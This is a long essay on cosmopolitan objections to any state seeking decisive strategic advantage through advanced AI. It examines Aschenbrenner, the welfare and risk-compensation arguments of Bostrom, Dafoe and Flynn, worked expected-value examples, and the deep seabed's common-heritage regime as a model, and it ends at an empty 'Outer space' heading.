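# Cosmopolitan arguments against any state seeking decisive AI advantage

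## The claim that no state may seek decisive AI advantage, and what it assumes

Cosmopolitanism is the view in moral and political philosophy that every human being counts equally, regardless of citizenship. Applied to artificial intelligence, it supports the conclusion that no single state, whether a democracy or a dictatorship, may try to gain mastery of the world through advanced AI, because the technology will shape the lives of everyone on earth. This claim concerns a state's standing, meaning its right to hold such power, rather than its ability to get that power or use it well. If true, it therefore applies even to a state that would govern kindly.

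The cosmopolitan objection differs from most criticism of the race to build powerful AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that the United States might lose such a race, that the race might start a war, and that humans might lose control of the AI. These warnings would no longer apply if someone could guarantee a quick, peaceful American victory with obedient AI. The cosmopolitan objection still would, because people in Lagos and Jakarta would live at the mercy of a power they had no part in choosing.

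### What a decisive advantage is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The term refers to a lead in technology and other means "sufficient to enable" whoever holds it "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes this definition in a 2025 post on the AI race. A decisive AI advantage is a lead of this kind that comes from AI. Under this definition, a state with such a lead could dominate the world but might choose not to.

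Writers who think AI could provide a decisive advantage usually begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive work as well as skilled humans. Such systems could do research on AI itself, helping to build better systems that would then do the research faster. People in the field call this loop an intelligence explosion. Its end point is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in nearly everything. Software is also easy to copy, so the leading state would have millions of artificial scientists. Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that, unless countries agree to slow down, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely". If a state developed weapons at that speed, a short lead in AI would put it far ahead in arms.

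Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the best-known description of decisive AI advantage in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He compares it to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce the same mismatch between great powers. He thinks nuclear weapons would not protect the weaker side, because better sensors would find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage its launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile. He adds that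 a lead of only months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were fast enough.

### Who seeks one

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have this advantage and says it "must win". He argues that an authoritarian government with superintelligence could make its rule permanent by policing its people with robots that never mutiny. A comfortable American lead, in his view, would also leave time to slow down at dangerous moments. He considers a treaty fanciful because each side would gain too much by breaking it, so he wants America to use its lead to enforce safety rules on everybody else. A cosmopolitan cannot dismiss this as national selfishness, because it is partly an argument on behalf of people everywhere. Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he does not know which values are right, and he wants rival values to be able to keep competing.

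In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI in *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The commission's definition of AGI included surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what most writers mean by superintelligence. Axios, in *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), described the aim as getting there first. On the day the report was published, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter that the commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". According to Mateusz, Lovely objected that the report cited nothing to show that China's government meant to gain a decisive advantage through AGI. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, say that China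 does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

President Trump has talked about AI in terms of winning. The White House promised "a new era of artificial intelligence dominance" in a press release, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). On 13 September 2026, Trump worried aloud about ceding America's edge over China and said that winning would itself help with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Rendall and colleagues quote another of his lines from those days: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 22 September, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot and everyone else", in the same speech in which he rejected international control of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026).

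These aims differ more than their slogans do. Aschenbrenner asks outright for the thing Bostrom defined. The commission wants to be first to a technology that might provide it. Trump wants to lead, and a country can lead the world in AI, as it can in aircraft or medicine, without being able to rule anybody. Read strictly, then, the cosmopolitan claim condemns Aschenbrenner's goal and leaves Trump's undecided until someone says what winning would consist of. (Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed that a coalition of democracies hold the lead, which complicates the matter again.)

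### Whether anyone could get one

In December 2026, the best AI models work for long stretches on their own, often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. AI agents are already crucial to AI engineering, which Rendall and colleagues regard as arguably the early stage of an intelligence explosion. No state has a decisive advantage, and experts disagree widely about whether any state could gain one. Aschenbrenner expects armies without superintelligence to be hopelessly outclassed within years, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligent attacker. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts put the chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think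 it has arrived.

The size of the present lead matters here. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, checked an earlier version of Trump's boast in January for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and rated it half-true. Experts put China's models only a few months behind, although America had a commanding lead in AI chips. A lead of a few months is decisive only if the intelligence explosion is very fast. Some of the analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that spies could shrink the gap further, and Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that China could easily steal the key methods from American laboratories. Inventions also have to go through procurement and production before they become weapons, and armies then have to learn to use them.

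Mateusz raises a different doubt, about what superior force can achieve. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to settle those countries' politics as it wished. Mateusz calls all three an "abject failure", which seems too strong for Iraq, where the Americans did overthrow the government. Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show that technology wins battles, while Mateusz uses Iraq to show that winning battles does not amount to rule. Bostrom's definition requires complete world domination, which means rule, so the historical record favors Mateusz. But that record may be a poor guide, because occupations fail in large part through their need for soldiers, police and local helpers, and the robot police that Aschenbrenner fears in a dictator's hands would need none of these.

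Even if the doubters are right, the cosmopolitan claim still applies, because it forbids *seeking* the advantage, and an attempt can do harm whether or not it succeeds. Mateusz describes how a failed race might leave two heavily armed powers in a standoff like the Cold War, with neither able to prevail and both worse off than before. Most of the people such a standoff would endanger live in neither country.

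### What cosmopolitans hold

The philosopher Thomas Pogge gave the usual definition of cosmopolitanism in a 1992 article, *Cosmopolitanism and Sovereignty*. He finds three elements in every cosmopolitan position. The first is individualism, the view that human beings are the ultimate units of moral concern and that families, nations and states matter only through their members. The second is universality, which means that every living human being has this status equally, whatever their sex, race, class or faith. The third is generality, which means that people are ultimate units of concern for everyone, not just for their compatriots or fellow believers.

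Arguments about AI rely mostly on Pogge's principle of generality. It requires a Canadian minister who sets AI policy to treat the policy's effects on Bolivians as reasons, along with its effects on Canadians. This rules out the nationalist view that, although Bolivians and Canadians are of equal worth, Canada's government need only look after Canadians because Bolivia has its own government.

Moral cosmopolitanism, the view just described, leaves open who should govern. Philosophers distinguish it from institutional cosmopolitanism, the further view that some political authority should be global. One can accept the moral view and reject the institutional one, for instance because one thinks that separate states, each with some regard for foreigners, serve human beings better than any world agency would. Pogge wanted to spread sovereignty over several levels, from the neighbourhood to the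 world, and opposed a centralised world state. The claim that no state may seek decisive AI advantage starts from the moral view alone. It may also depend on the institutional view, because somebody has to uphold the rule, and a body strong enough to restrain the United States or China would in effect be a global authority.

### The argument in four steps

In its simplest form the argument runs as follows.

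1. Advanced AI will deeply affect everyone.
2. All persons count equally, and they count for everyone.
3. So no part of humanity has standing to control advanced AI alone.
4. So no state may seek such control.

The first line is probably true if AI becomes even roughly as powerful as its builders expect. But "everyone" does not imply "everyone equally", which could mean several things.

It could mean equal exposure, with AI equally likely to reach each person and affecting each just as strongly, but this is false. In 2018 the technologist Kai-Fu Lee predicted that some countries would have no choice but to become a "vassal state to the U.S. or China", handing over their data and doing as they were told in return for help in feeding their poor. Chavez (2023), in *Vassals vs. Rivals*, thought this too simple, since Britain, France, India, the United Arab Emirates and others were building their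 own AI industries. But Chavez agreed that much of the Global South was at risk of becoming vassals, because countries without such industries would have to buy their AI from abroad. Exposure would be closest to equal if humans lost control of an AI with its own aims, which might harm Americans and Malawians alike.

Equal stakes is a separate claim, that each person has as much to gain or lose as everyone else. It is also false, except in the extreme case where everyone's life is at risk. A family in Manila that lives on one call-centre wage has more at stake in automation than a landowner with savings, even if AI reaches both on the same day.

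The argument requires equal claims, meaning that each person's interests must carry the same weight in deciding what a state may do. This is Pogge's universality, a moral premise that no fact about AI could prove or refute. Given this premise, uneven exposure does not weaken the argument and may strengthen it, since the people with the least protection against a dominant state would mostly live outside that state.

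The third line does not follow from the first two. When the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, raises interest rates, borrowers in Ghana feel it, but hardly anyone concludes that the Federal Reserve has no standing to set American rates. Deep effects on outsiders do not by themselves entitle them to a share of control. Neither does equal concern, since a ruler could weigh every person's interests with perfect fairness and still decide everything alone. Mateusz notes that advocates of racing usually assume that an American decisive advantage would be good, other things being equal. If they are right, someone who accepts the first two lines could defend one state's control on grounds of equal concern.

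The argument still needs a reason why people should not be at another's mercy, even when the other is kind. The Federal Reserve can make borrowing more expensive in Ghana, but it cannot dismiss Ghana's government, and Ghanaians still have their own means of responding. By definition, nobody would have any means of responding to the holder of a decisive advantage. This difference makes the third line far more plausible for decisive advantage than for leadership in AI generally. But the objection to being at another's mercy is still an additional premise, about domination, and someone can believe in the equality of persons without accepting it.

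The step to the fourth line also assumes that events could unfold so that nobody gains the advantage. The prohibition holds without exception only if this is true. A state with no standing to dominate the world might still be justified in seeking the power to do so if a worse state would otherwise certainly get it, just as a passenger with no right to command a ship may grab the wheel if the alternative is a drunk. Aschenbrenner's case for America rests on this reasoning. Whether an outcome in which nobody gains the advantage is possible depends on facts about verification and enforcement, which cannot be derived from any principle of equality.

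Defenders of the claim make three kinds of argument. Some judge AI policy by its effects on everyone's well-being, as Bostrom does. Others appeal to human rights and to the duties a state owes to people abroad whom its activities foreseeably harm. Democratic theorists hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. The welfare argument supports the claim less firmly than the other two, because it would permit one state's control if that turned out best for everyone, whereas a right or a vote would be much harder to override. The main objections are political. Strong states rarely renounce a power within their reach, and a ban that nobody can enforce restrains only those who obey it. An authority that could enforce the ban on everyone might itself hold a decisive advantage over the world.

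## Counting everyone's welfare equally: Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn on superintelligence policy

The "common good principle" that Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence* is a forerunner of the welfare argument, which counts compatriots no more than anyone else. Under this principle, people should build superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity and to serve widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom wanted companies and governments to commit to it early, while doing so would cost them little. For instance, a company could pledge to share with all of humanity whatever it earned above a trillion dollars a year. Since hardly any company expected to earn that much, the pledge would cost its shareholders almost nothing.

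Bostrom had already argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that every human being, and probably many animals, should get a significant share of what a superintelligence could provide. He thought the exact shares mattered little, because even a tiny share might secure a very long and very good life. He worried more that the builders would make the machine serve only themselves or whoever had commissioned it.

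In 2017, the Future of Life Institute's conference at Asilomar in California adopted a version of the principle, adding that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene explained the thinking in the institute's *shared benefit principle* (2018). He said the power would first go to some person, company or nation, so people should agree beforehand that it is "not a private good". He considered the principle itself fairly straightforward, but saw value in establishing the expectation before anyone had a strong selfish reason to flout it.

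The common good principle covers who benefits from superintelligence but not who controls it. A state that built superintelligence alone, disarmed its rivals and then wiped out malaria in Malawi would have satisfied much of the principle. Judging whether equal concern for welfare rules out dominance requires a more detailed account of what people would gain and lose.

### How special circumstances shift any starting view

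Bostrom worked out such an account at Oxford with the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the researcher Carrick Flynn. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), published in a 2020 Oxford University Press collection, they assume that superintelligence may arrive this century and ask what would follow for policy. They look for policy changes that people with very different moral theories should all accept, without defending any theory themselves.

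They call this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a moral or political view, and the arrow shows how the prospect of superintelligence should move someone who holds that view. Suppose someone now gives economic equality a weight of *X*. In special circumstances *Y*, that person should give it a new weight, *f<sub>Y</sub>(X)*, which might simply be *X* plus some amount. A conservative who would spend 1% of national income on poor people abroad and a socialist who would spend 20% would both move in the same direction but still disagree.

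Superintelligence might give two countries more reason than usual to harm each other. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn leave out this kind of change because, although one could turn it into general advice that countries should attack each other more, nobody would want everyone to follow that advice. They do not apply this test to the race for decisive advantage, but it seems to rule that out too, since a government may think it wise to race ahead of its rivals but will hardly want them to do the same.

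A commenter on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary of the paper, pointed out a weakness in this method. The same facts may matter in barely related ways to people with different values. Enormous wealth might satisfy most of what someone who cares mainly about material consumption wants from AI policy, without addressing the concerns of someone who cares mainly about dignity and relationships. This difficulty comes up repeatedly when the paper discusses how the world should divide the gains from superintelligence.

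### Compensation for risk

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If somebody builds a superintelligence that might kill everyone, she shares the risk, although nobody asked her and she has no part in the project. They conclude that fairness requires the builders to give her a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. The same holds for everyone alive during the transition to superintelligence.

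Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn generalize this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people whom others put at risk, even before any harm occurs. This matters most where nobody could pay compensation afterwards, because the victims would be dead or those responsible would lack the money. They caution that inventors also create unpaid benefits for strangers, and that a rule charging inventors for every risk without crediting those benefits might stop useful experiments.

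The girl's share should be larger when the danger is greater. Suppose, for illustration, that death is worth 0 to her and her present life is worth 1. If the project carries a 10% risk of killing her, she breaks even only if life after a success is worth about 1.11, because 0.9 × 1.11 is roughly 1. At a 50% risk, her life would have to become twice as good. All of this improvement has to come in the futures that go well, because in the others nobody survives to give or receive compensation.

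The argument works against any builder who keeps the proceeds, but it does not show that the builder needed the girl's permission. A neighbor who drives a bulldozer through your garden wrongs you even if he leaves a generous check. A state could likewise pay the girl handsomely while giving her no say in whether it took the risk. The argument also applies equally to a company, an alliance or a United Nations laboratory, all of which would expose her to the same danger. It counts against a single state in particular only if single states are less likely to pay than other builders.

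### Insurance against losing

The paper's next argument appeals to self-interest. The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their talents or place in society. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people are partly behind a real veil, because nobody is sure who will build advanced AI, where or when. Most people also gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer. They should therefore prefer a guaranteed share of the gains to a gamble on taking everything, which makes an agreement to redistribute some of the gains a kind of insurance.

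Suppose, for example, that well-being equals the square root of wealth, and that two equally matched countries compete for a prize of 100 units. Each has an even chance of winning the whole prize, so its average well-being is 5, half the square root of 100. If they agree to split the prize instead, each gets 50 units for certain and a well-being of about 7.

Bostrom and colleagues extend this reasoning from wealth to power. They suggest that most people would rather be sure of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. The expected number of lives is the same, so the preference shows that power, too, has diminishing returns. They infer that power should stay widely spread, at least enough for individuals to keep a decent degree of control over their own lives, perhaps through inalienable rights.

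This argument bears directly on dominance, and it has some force. But a dominant state could grant everyone such rights and remain dominant, and the guarantee would last only as long as the state wished to honor it. The argument also weakens as states learn which of them are likely to win. American and Chinese models are only months apart, so each government still has some reason to insure itself against the other's victory. Azerbaijan's government can be nearly certain that it will not build the first superintelligence, so it has every reason to want the insurance but very little to offer in return. Self-interest might lead the two frontrunners to make a deal with each other and leave everybody else out. Including the girl in the village takes a moral reason, which Rawls meant his imaginary veil to supply.

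Bostrom and colleagues also warn that superintelligence could upset the distribution of wealth and power in two ways. "Concentration" means that income or influence becomes more unequal, in the extreme case until one nation, organization or individual owns everything. "Permutation" means that people change places, so that their current rank no longer predicts their future one. A first mover with a decisive advantage might determine the whole future, and automated police might let a regime survive without support from its own elites or public. People who dislike such changes, or expect to lose from them, should favor continuity. But few of the world's poor have much reason to value continuity for its own sake, since it would also preserve the inequality of 2026.

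### The price of generosity

Bostrom and colleagues use a basic income of $40,000 a year for every person on earth to show how small a share of output generosity would take in a much richer world. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, this income would total about $304 trillion a year. For that to be 5% of the world's yearly product, the product would have to be about $6 quadrillion, which is 75 times the 2017 figure at market exchange rates and about 50 times the figure adjusted for local prices.

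That takes roughly six doublings of the world economy. Over the past century, output per person has doubled about every 35 years, so six doublings at that pace would take about two centuries. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who expects doublings every year or even every month once machines match human minds. At those rates, six doublings would take between six months and six years.

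A rich enough state could do the same from its own budget. Bostrom and colleagues describe one that could give everybody in the world an excellent life for just 0.1% of its GDP. Paying everyone $40,000 from that 0.1% would require a GDP of about $304 quadrillion, nearly 4,000 times world output in 2017. That is only about twelve doublings of 2017 world output. Once a state is that rich, it hardly matters whether it gives away 0.1% or 10%, provided it gives something.

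Bostrom and colleagues call this small but non-zero generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny positive quantity. They give the example of a planner who cares a great deal about people who want cheap meat and only a little about animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming. As the country gets richer, the cost of helping the animals matters less, until even slight concern is enough for the planner to bring in a law to help them. A planner who cared nothing for animals would never do so. They conclude that in a very rich world, raising the average level of altruism matters less than keeping it above zero.

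This seems to weaken the case against dominance. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they give two ways to secure a generous future. Many actors with different values could shape it together, or one extremely powerful actor could happen to be slightly generous. But having many actors makes it less likely that nobody gives anything. If each of five independent powers has a 70% chance of being generous enough, relying on one of them leaves a 30% chance that nobody gives, while relying on all five leaves a chance of about 0.2%, provided the generous ones are free to act.

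Growth also cannot make everything plentiful. Cheap medicine and a good income could reach everyone, because one person's share need not reduce another's. But however rich the world becomes, a state can dominate only if others are dominated. Growth therefore addresses the objection that dominance will leave foreigners poor, but not the objection that it will leave them at another state's mercy.

### Why foreigners' welfare should count

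Bostrom and colleagues don't challenge their readers' moral starting points, so they never argue that a Bolivian's welfare should count as much as a Canadian's, or that foreigners' welfare should count at all. The usual arguments for impartiality come from two philosophers of the 1970s.

Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) while refugees from East Bengal were starving. He asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. They ought to wade in and save the child, even though it will muddy their clothes. Singer explains that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. This principle makes no exception for distance or nationality, so the refugee has the same claim as the child in the pond. Critics usually object that the principle asks too much of ordinary people, but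 that objection would be hard for a state to make if it could end world poverty for 0.1% of its income.

Charles Beitz based his argument on justice in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). Rawls had assumed that the people behind his veil of ignorance all belonged to one society, but Beitz thought they should not know their country either. Nobody deserves to be born above an oil field, so people who did not know where they would live would want to share the benefits of natural resources. Beitz also argued that trade and investment had joined the world's economies into a single scheme of cooperation, so principles of fair distribution apply to it as they do within a country. This second argument fits advanced AI well, because American models rely on chips from Taiwan, Dutch chipmaking machines, and text written by people all over the world. Singer's argument applies more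 widely, however, because the girl in Azerbaijan has a claim to rescue even if her village trades with nobody.

Many people reply that a state may favor its own citizens. David Miller argued in *On Nationality* (1995) that members of a nation owe each other more than they owe strangers, somewhat as members of a family do. In 1988, Robert Goodin had defended favoring citizens on grounds that even an impartial observer could accept. He argued that everyone does better if each state looks after particular people, just as swimmers are safer when each lifeguard watches one stretch of beach. Both views allow a government to fund its own schools and hospitals before those of other countries, but they do much less to justify seeking decisive advantage. A father may pay for his own daughter's violin lessons and not the neighbor's, but he may not gamble with the life of the neighbor's child to improve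 his daughter's prospects. Goodin's reasoning also fails once one state can overpower all the others, because the others can then no longer protect their own people.

### Whether equal welfare forbids dominance

Suppose, then, that everyone's welfare counts equally, and that a state with about 4% of the world's population, like the United States, could gain decisive advantage. As an illustration, let a catastrophe that kills everyone be worth 0 and a future that is good for everyone be worth 1. A future that is good only for that state's citizens is then worth 0.04.

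Now compare two policies. Under shared control, several powers govern advanced AI together, with a 15% risk of catastrophe because they may quarrel or bungle the job. If they succeed, the future is good for everyone, so this policy has an expected value of 0.85. Under dominance, one state is in charge and the risk of catastrophe is only 10%. The state may or may not share the benefits afterwards. If *p* is the chance that it does, dominance has an expected value of

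0.9 × (*p* + 0.04 × (1 − *p*)).

This exceeds 0.85 only if *p* is above about 94%. The state would have to be almost certain to share, because five percentage points of extra safety make up for only a small risk of leaving out 96% of humanity.

If shared control carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, its expected value falls to 0.5, and dominance does better once the chance that the dominant state shares exceeds about 54%. If the two policies are equally dangerous, dominance can at best match shared control, and only if the state is certain to share. So equal concern for welfare can forbid or recommend dominance, depending on the risks and on how the winner would behave, and people disagree about both. Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead in effect assumes that shared control is very dangerous and that America would behave well.

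The result also depends on how bad the outcome would be if the winner did not share. Valuing that outcome at 0.04 treats the other 96% of humanity as if they were dead. They might instead live much as they do now, or under a permanent tyranny worse than death. The table shows how likely the winner must be to share, in each case, for dominance to be the better choice.

| If the winner does not share, the future is worth | Shared control carries a 15% risk | Shared control carries a 50% risk |
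|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (others live roughly as today) | 89% | 11% |
| 0.04 (others get nothing of value) | 94% | 54% |
| −0.5 (lasting tyranny) | 96% | 70% |

In every row of the table, if shared control is fairly safe, dominance is better only when the winner is almost certain to keep its promise. The comparison depends almost entirely on how a selfish winner would treat the rest of the world if shared control is very dangerous.

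The 10% risk under dominance is also doubtful. It has to include the risk from the attempt to become dominant, which may fail or start a war, as well as the risk afterwards. Bostrom and colleagues warn that developers who race to be first may "throw caution to the wind". If racing makes dominance riskier than shared control, the case for dominance fails however generous the dominant state would later be.

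Each government would also be estimating *p* for itself, and every government thinks well of its own intentions. If Washington and Beijing each put their own chance of sharing at 95%, both will conclude that they should race, and their race will raise the danger for everyone. Someone who cares only about total welfare could therefore support a flat rule against seeking decisive advantage, reasoning that states will misjudge the exceptions in their own favor. This is probably the best welfare argument for the cosmopolitan claim. But it too depends on facts, here about how governments judge themselves, and a desperate enough situation could still justify breaking the rule.

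Bostrom and colleagues imagine such a situation, in which superintelligence might lead to a cheap device that almost anyone could use to destroy humanity. Preventing that could require extreme measures, such as worldwide surveillance or central control of the technology. They therefore say that policymakers might prefer a path that gives "some actor" a decisive strategic advantage, to use if the world needs stabilizing. The actor need not be a state, and they want it to step in only if failure to coordinate would otherwise bring catastrophe, but it must have the power before the emergency arises. Their concern for everyone's survival thus leads them to leave room for what the cosmopolitan claim forbids.

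Bostrom and colleagues are similarly flexible about political participation. Two reasons to let people take part in decisions are that their opinions carry useful information and that taking part protects their interests. But a superintelligence, they point out, might gather the information better and learn people's preferences without asking. Participation might still have value in itself, or wanting it might come to seem "quaint and perverse" if it only made decisions worse. They offer this as an illustration rather than a proposal. Still, it shows that an argument about welfare alone gives the girl in Azerbaijan little protection if someone else can look after her welfare without involving her.

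### Bostrom's proposals of 2025 and 2026

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, including America's rivals. He compares this with an American national project modeled on the Manhattan Project. The United States has 4.2% of the world's population, so even a perfectly democratic American project would exclude 95.8% of humanity from ownership and influence. In 2018, he and his colleagues were mainly concerned that everyone should receive benefits, but here he also treats exclusion from influence as a drawback.

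Bostrom backs the comparison with a calculation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If 4.2% of people hold equal shares in a project and everybody else holds nothing, the coefficient is about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the figure for the world's stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is more equal but still enormously unequal. He concedes that shareholding would give people in poor countries very little influence per person, but argues that the realistic alternatives would give them even less. He thinks a project run by the United Nations would include more people but doubts that the powers that matter would ever fund it or give way to it.

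Spreading the shares would still leave some power concentrated, however. In Bostrom's main example, the company is legally based in the United States, whose government could block its products or restrict their export. In one version, cooperating governments would help a single company gain a "big lead" and hold back its competitors. If that lead amounted to decisive advantage, the US government would still control the police and the army, even though foreign shareholders owned part of the advantage. To address this danger, Bostrom suggests that the company could place data centers in several countries, and that a group of foreign governments could hold digital keys that let them jointly shut the machines down if the United States seized the company. The keys would do more than the shares to prevent dominance, because outsiders could use them to resist. In a preface, Bostrom describes the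 scheme as close to the status quo and says he does not hold it with great conviction.

He has also grown more cautious about relying on a generous winner. In the 2025 paper he imagines one person who ends up owning 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1% of them. That one galaxy, with something like 100 billion stars, would be enough to give each living human about ten solar systems. But he lists reasons this might not happen. States, charities and philanthropists might behave differently after such a transformation, and some people want to have more than others, which no amount of growth can give to everyone. A distant promise of galaxies may also do little to calm a rival government today. *AGI and World Government*, from the Oxford organization Forethought, notes that the first project to build AGI might hand power back to others, but that the project itself would decide whether to do so.

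In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) turns from ownership to the question of how soon to launch superintelligence, counting only the interests of people now alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he supposes that a successful superintelligence could raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone, life expectancy still rises when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, meaning for any risk below about 97%. The paper's later models allow for progress in safety research, and many of them favor moving fast and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would favor an even earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

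The mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for rushing and, in his reply, *full speed ahead*, called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he mentions in the preface that he set aside the perspective on which future generations count. That omission matters a good deal because, if billions of future lives count equally, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction far outweighs the harm of a few years' delay. Years earlier, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom had pointed out that the long-run assessment of AI policy may depend on whether one aims to benefit the present generation or all generations.

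The 2026 paper gives supporters of dominance a new argument. If negotiating shared control took an extra year, some 62 million people would die during that year, and a single state might act sooner. But the argument works only if the medicine reaches everyone. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but leaves the question outside his paper. Suppose a woman in Malawi has 40 years left to live and would get the 1,400-year lifespan only if the winner shared the medicine. By his formula, if she is certain of a share, the launch raises her life expectancy as long as its risk of killing her is below 97%. If her chance of a share is 1%, that limit falls to about 25%. If she has no chance of a share, any risk of the launch killing her lowers her life expectancy.

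## Resources no state may claim: the deep seabed as a model for AI

International law already forbids states to take some resources for themselves, however generously they would share them. The clearest case is the deep seabed. Its legal status is "the common heritage of mankind", which means that no state may claim it and an international body manages it for everyone. If advanced AI could have this status, the case against dominance would no longer depend, as the welfare argument does, on a guess about how kindly the winner would behave.

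### Pardo's speech

On 1 November 1967, Arvid Pardo, the ambassador of Malta, which had been independent for three years, spoke to a committee of the UN General Assembly about the ocean floor. Much of his speech concerned manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of ore that lie on the seabed several kilometers down. Citing a book by John Mero, he said that the Pacific nodules held enough copper for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 40 years' worth on land. He complained that the law of the time encouraged whoever had the technology to take these resources.

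Pardo worried more about domination than about wealth. The minutes of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967) record his warning that some countries might use their technical skill to seek "near-unbreakable world dominance" through control of the seabed. He expected a scramble bigger than the colonial one for Africa, a worse arms race, and two or three powers pulling ahead of everyone else. Cosmopolitans now make nearly the same argument about superintelligence. Pardo also read out the complaint of an American congressman who saw no need to rush and thought new rules would deter investors before anyone had developed the technology, an objection now familiar from debates about AI.

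Pardo was badly wrong about the timing. Nearly sixty years after his speech, nobody mines the deep seabed commercially, and no country has come close to using it to dominate the world. The rules that grew out of the speech therefore can't be credited with preventing dominance, because nobody has yet been in a position to achieve it that way.

Elisabeth Mann Borgese summarizes Pardo's proposals in her introduction to his *The Common Heritage* (1975). He wanted the General Assembly to declare the seabed beyond national limits a common heritage of mankind, agree on principles for its use, and then negotiate a treaty to set up an organization that would manage its wealth for all. A world congress of lawyers had already used the phrase that July, when it called the high seas "the common heritage of all mankind".

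The idea had support at first, even in Washington. In May 1970, President Nixon proposed a treaty under which all nations would give up their claims to deep seabed resources and regard those resources as the common heritage of mankind. That December, the United States voted for a UN General Assembly declaration to that effect. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea followed in 1982, after nine years of negotiation. Its Article 136 declares the international seabed, which the Convention calls "the Area", and its resources to be the common heritage of mankind.

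### The bargain of 1994

President Reagan refused to sign the Convention because of Part XI, its chapter on seabed mining. That chapter would have required mining companies to hand over technology to developing countries and to the Enterprise, a mining company that the treaty's members would jointly own and help fund. It would also have limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Other industrial countries had similar complaints.

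In 1990 the UN's secretary-general opened informal talks to win these countries over, as the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* recounts. By then, commercial mining looked unlikely before the next century, and governments had become keener on free markets. After fifteen meetings, the negotiators produced a supplementary agreement that overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict. The General Assembly adopted it in July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to *United Nations* (1994), a published edition of the text.

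The industrial states got most of what they wanted. Under the agreement the UN General Assembly adopted, no country has to pay for the Enterprise's mines, and the production limits are gone. Developing countries that want mining technology must try to buy it on the open market at commercial prices. If they can't get it, the Authority may ask companies and their governments to cooperate.

The agreement also changed who can block a decision. The International Seabed Authority, which manages the Area from Kingston, Jamaica, has a Council of 36 states divided into voting groups. One group consists of four large consumers or importers of the metals. The United States can have a seat in this group if it wants one, because it had the biggest economy when the Convention took effect. A majority within any group can veto an important decision, so three large consumers can block one that the other 33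 members support.

The negotiators did not change Article 136 or the ban on national claims. Powerful states seem more willing to agree that nobody owns a thing than to share the means of using it. This is discouraging for AI, where the technology is itself the resource. Governments could drop compulsory technology transfer and still hold the seabed in common, but an AI treaty meant to give every country access would have little left without such transfer.

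### Outer space

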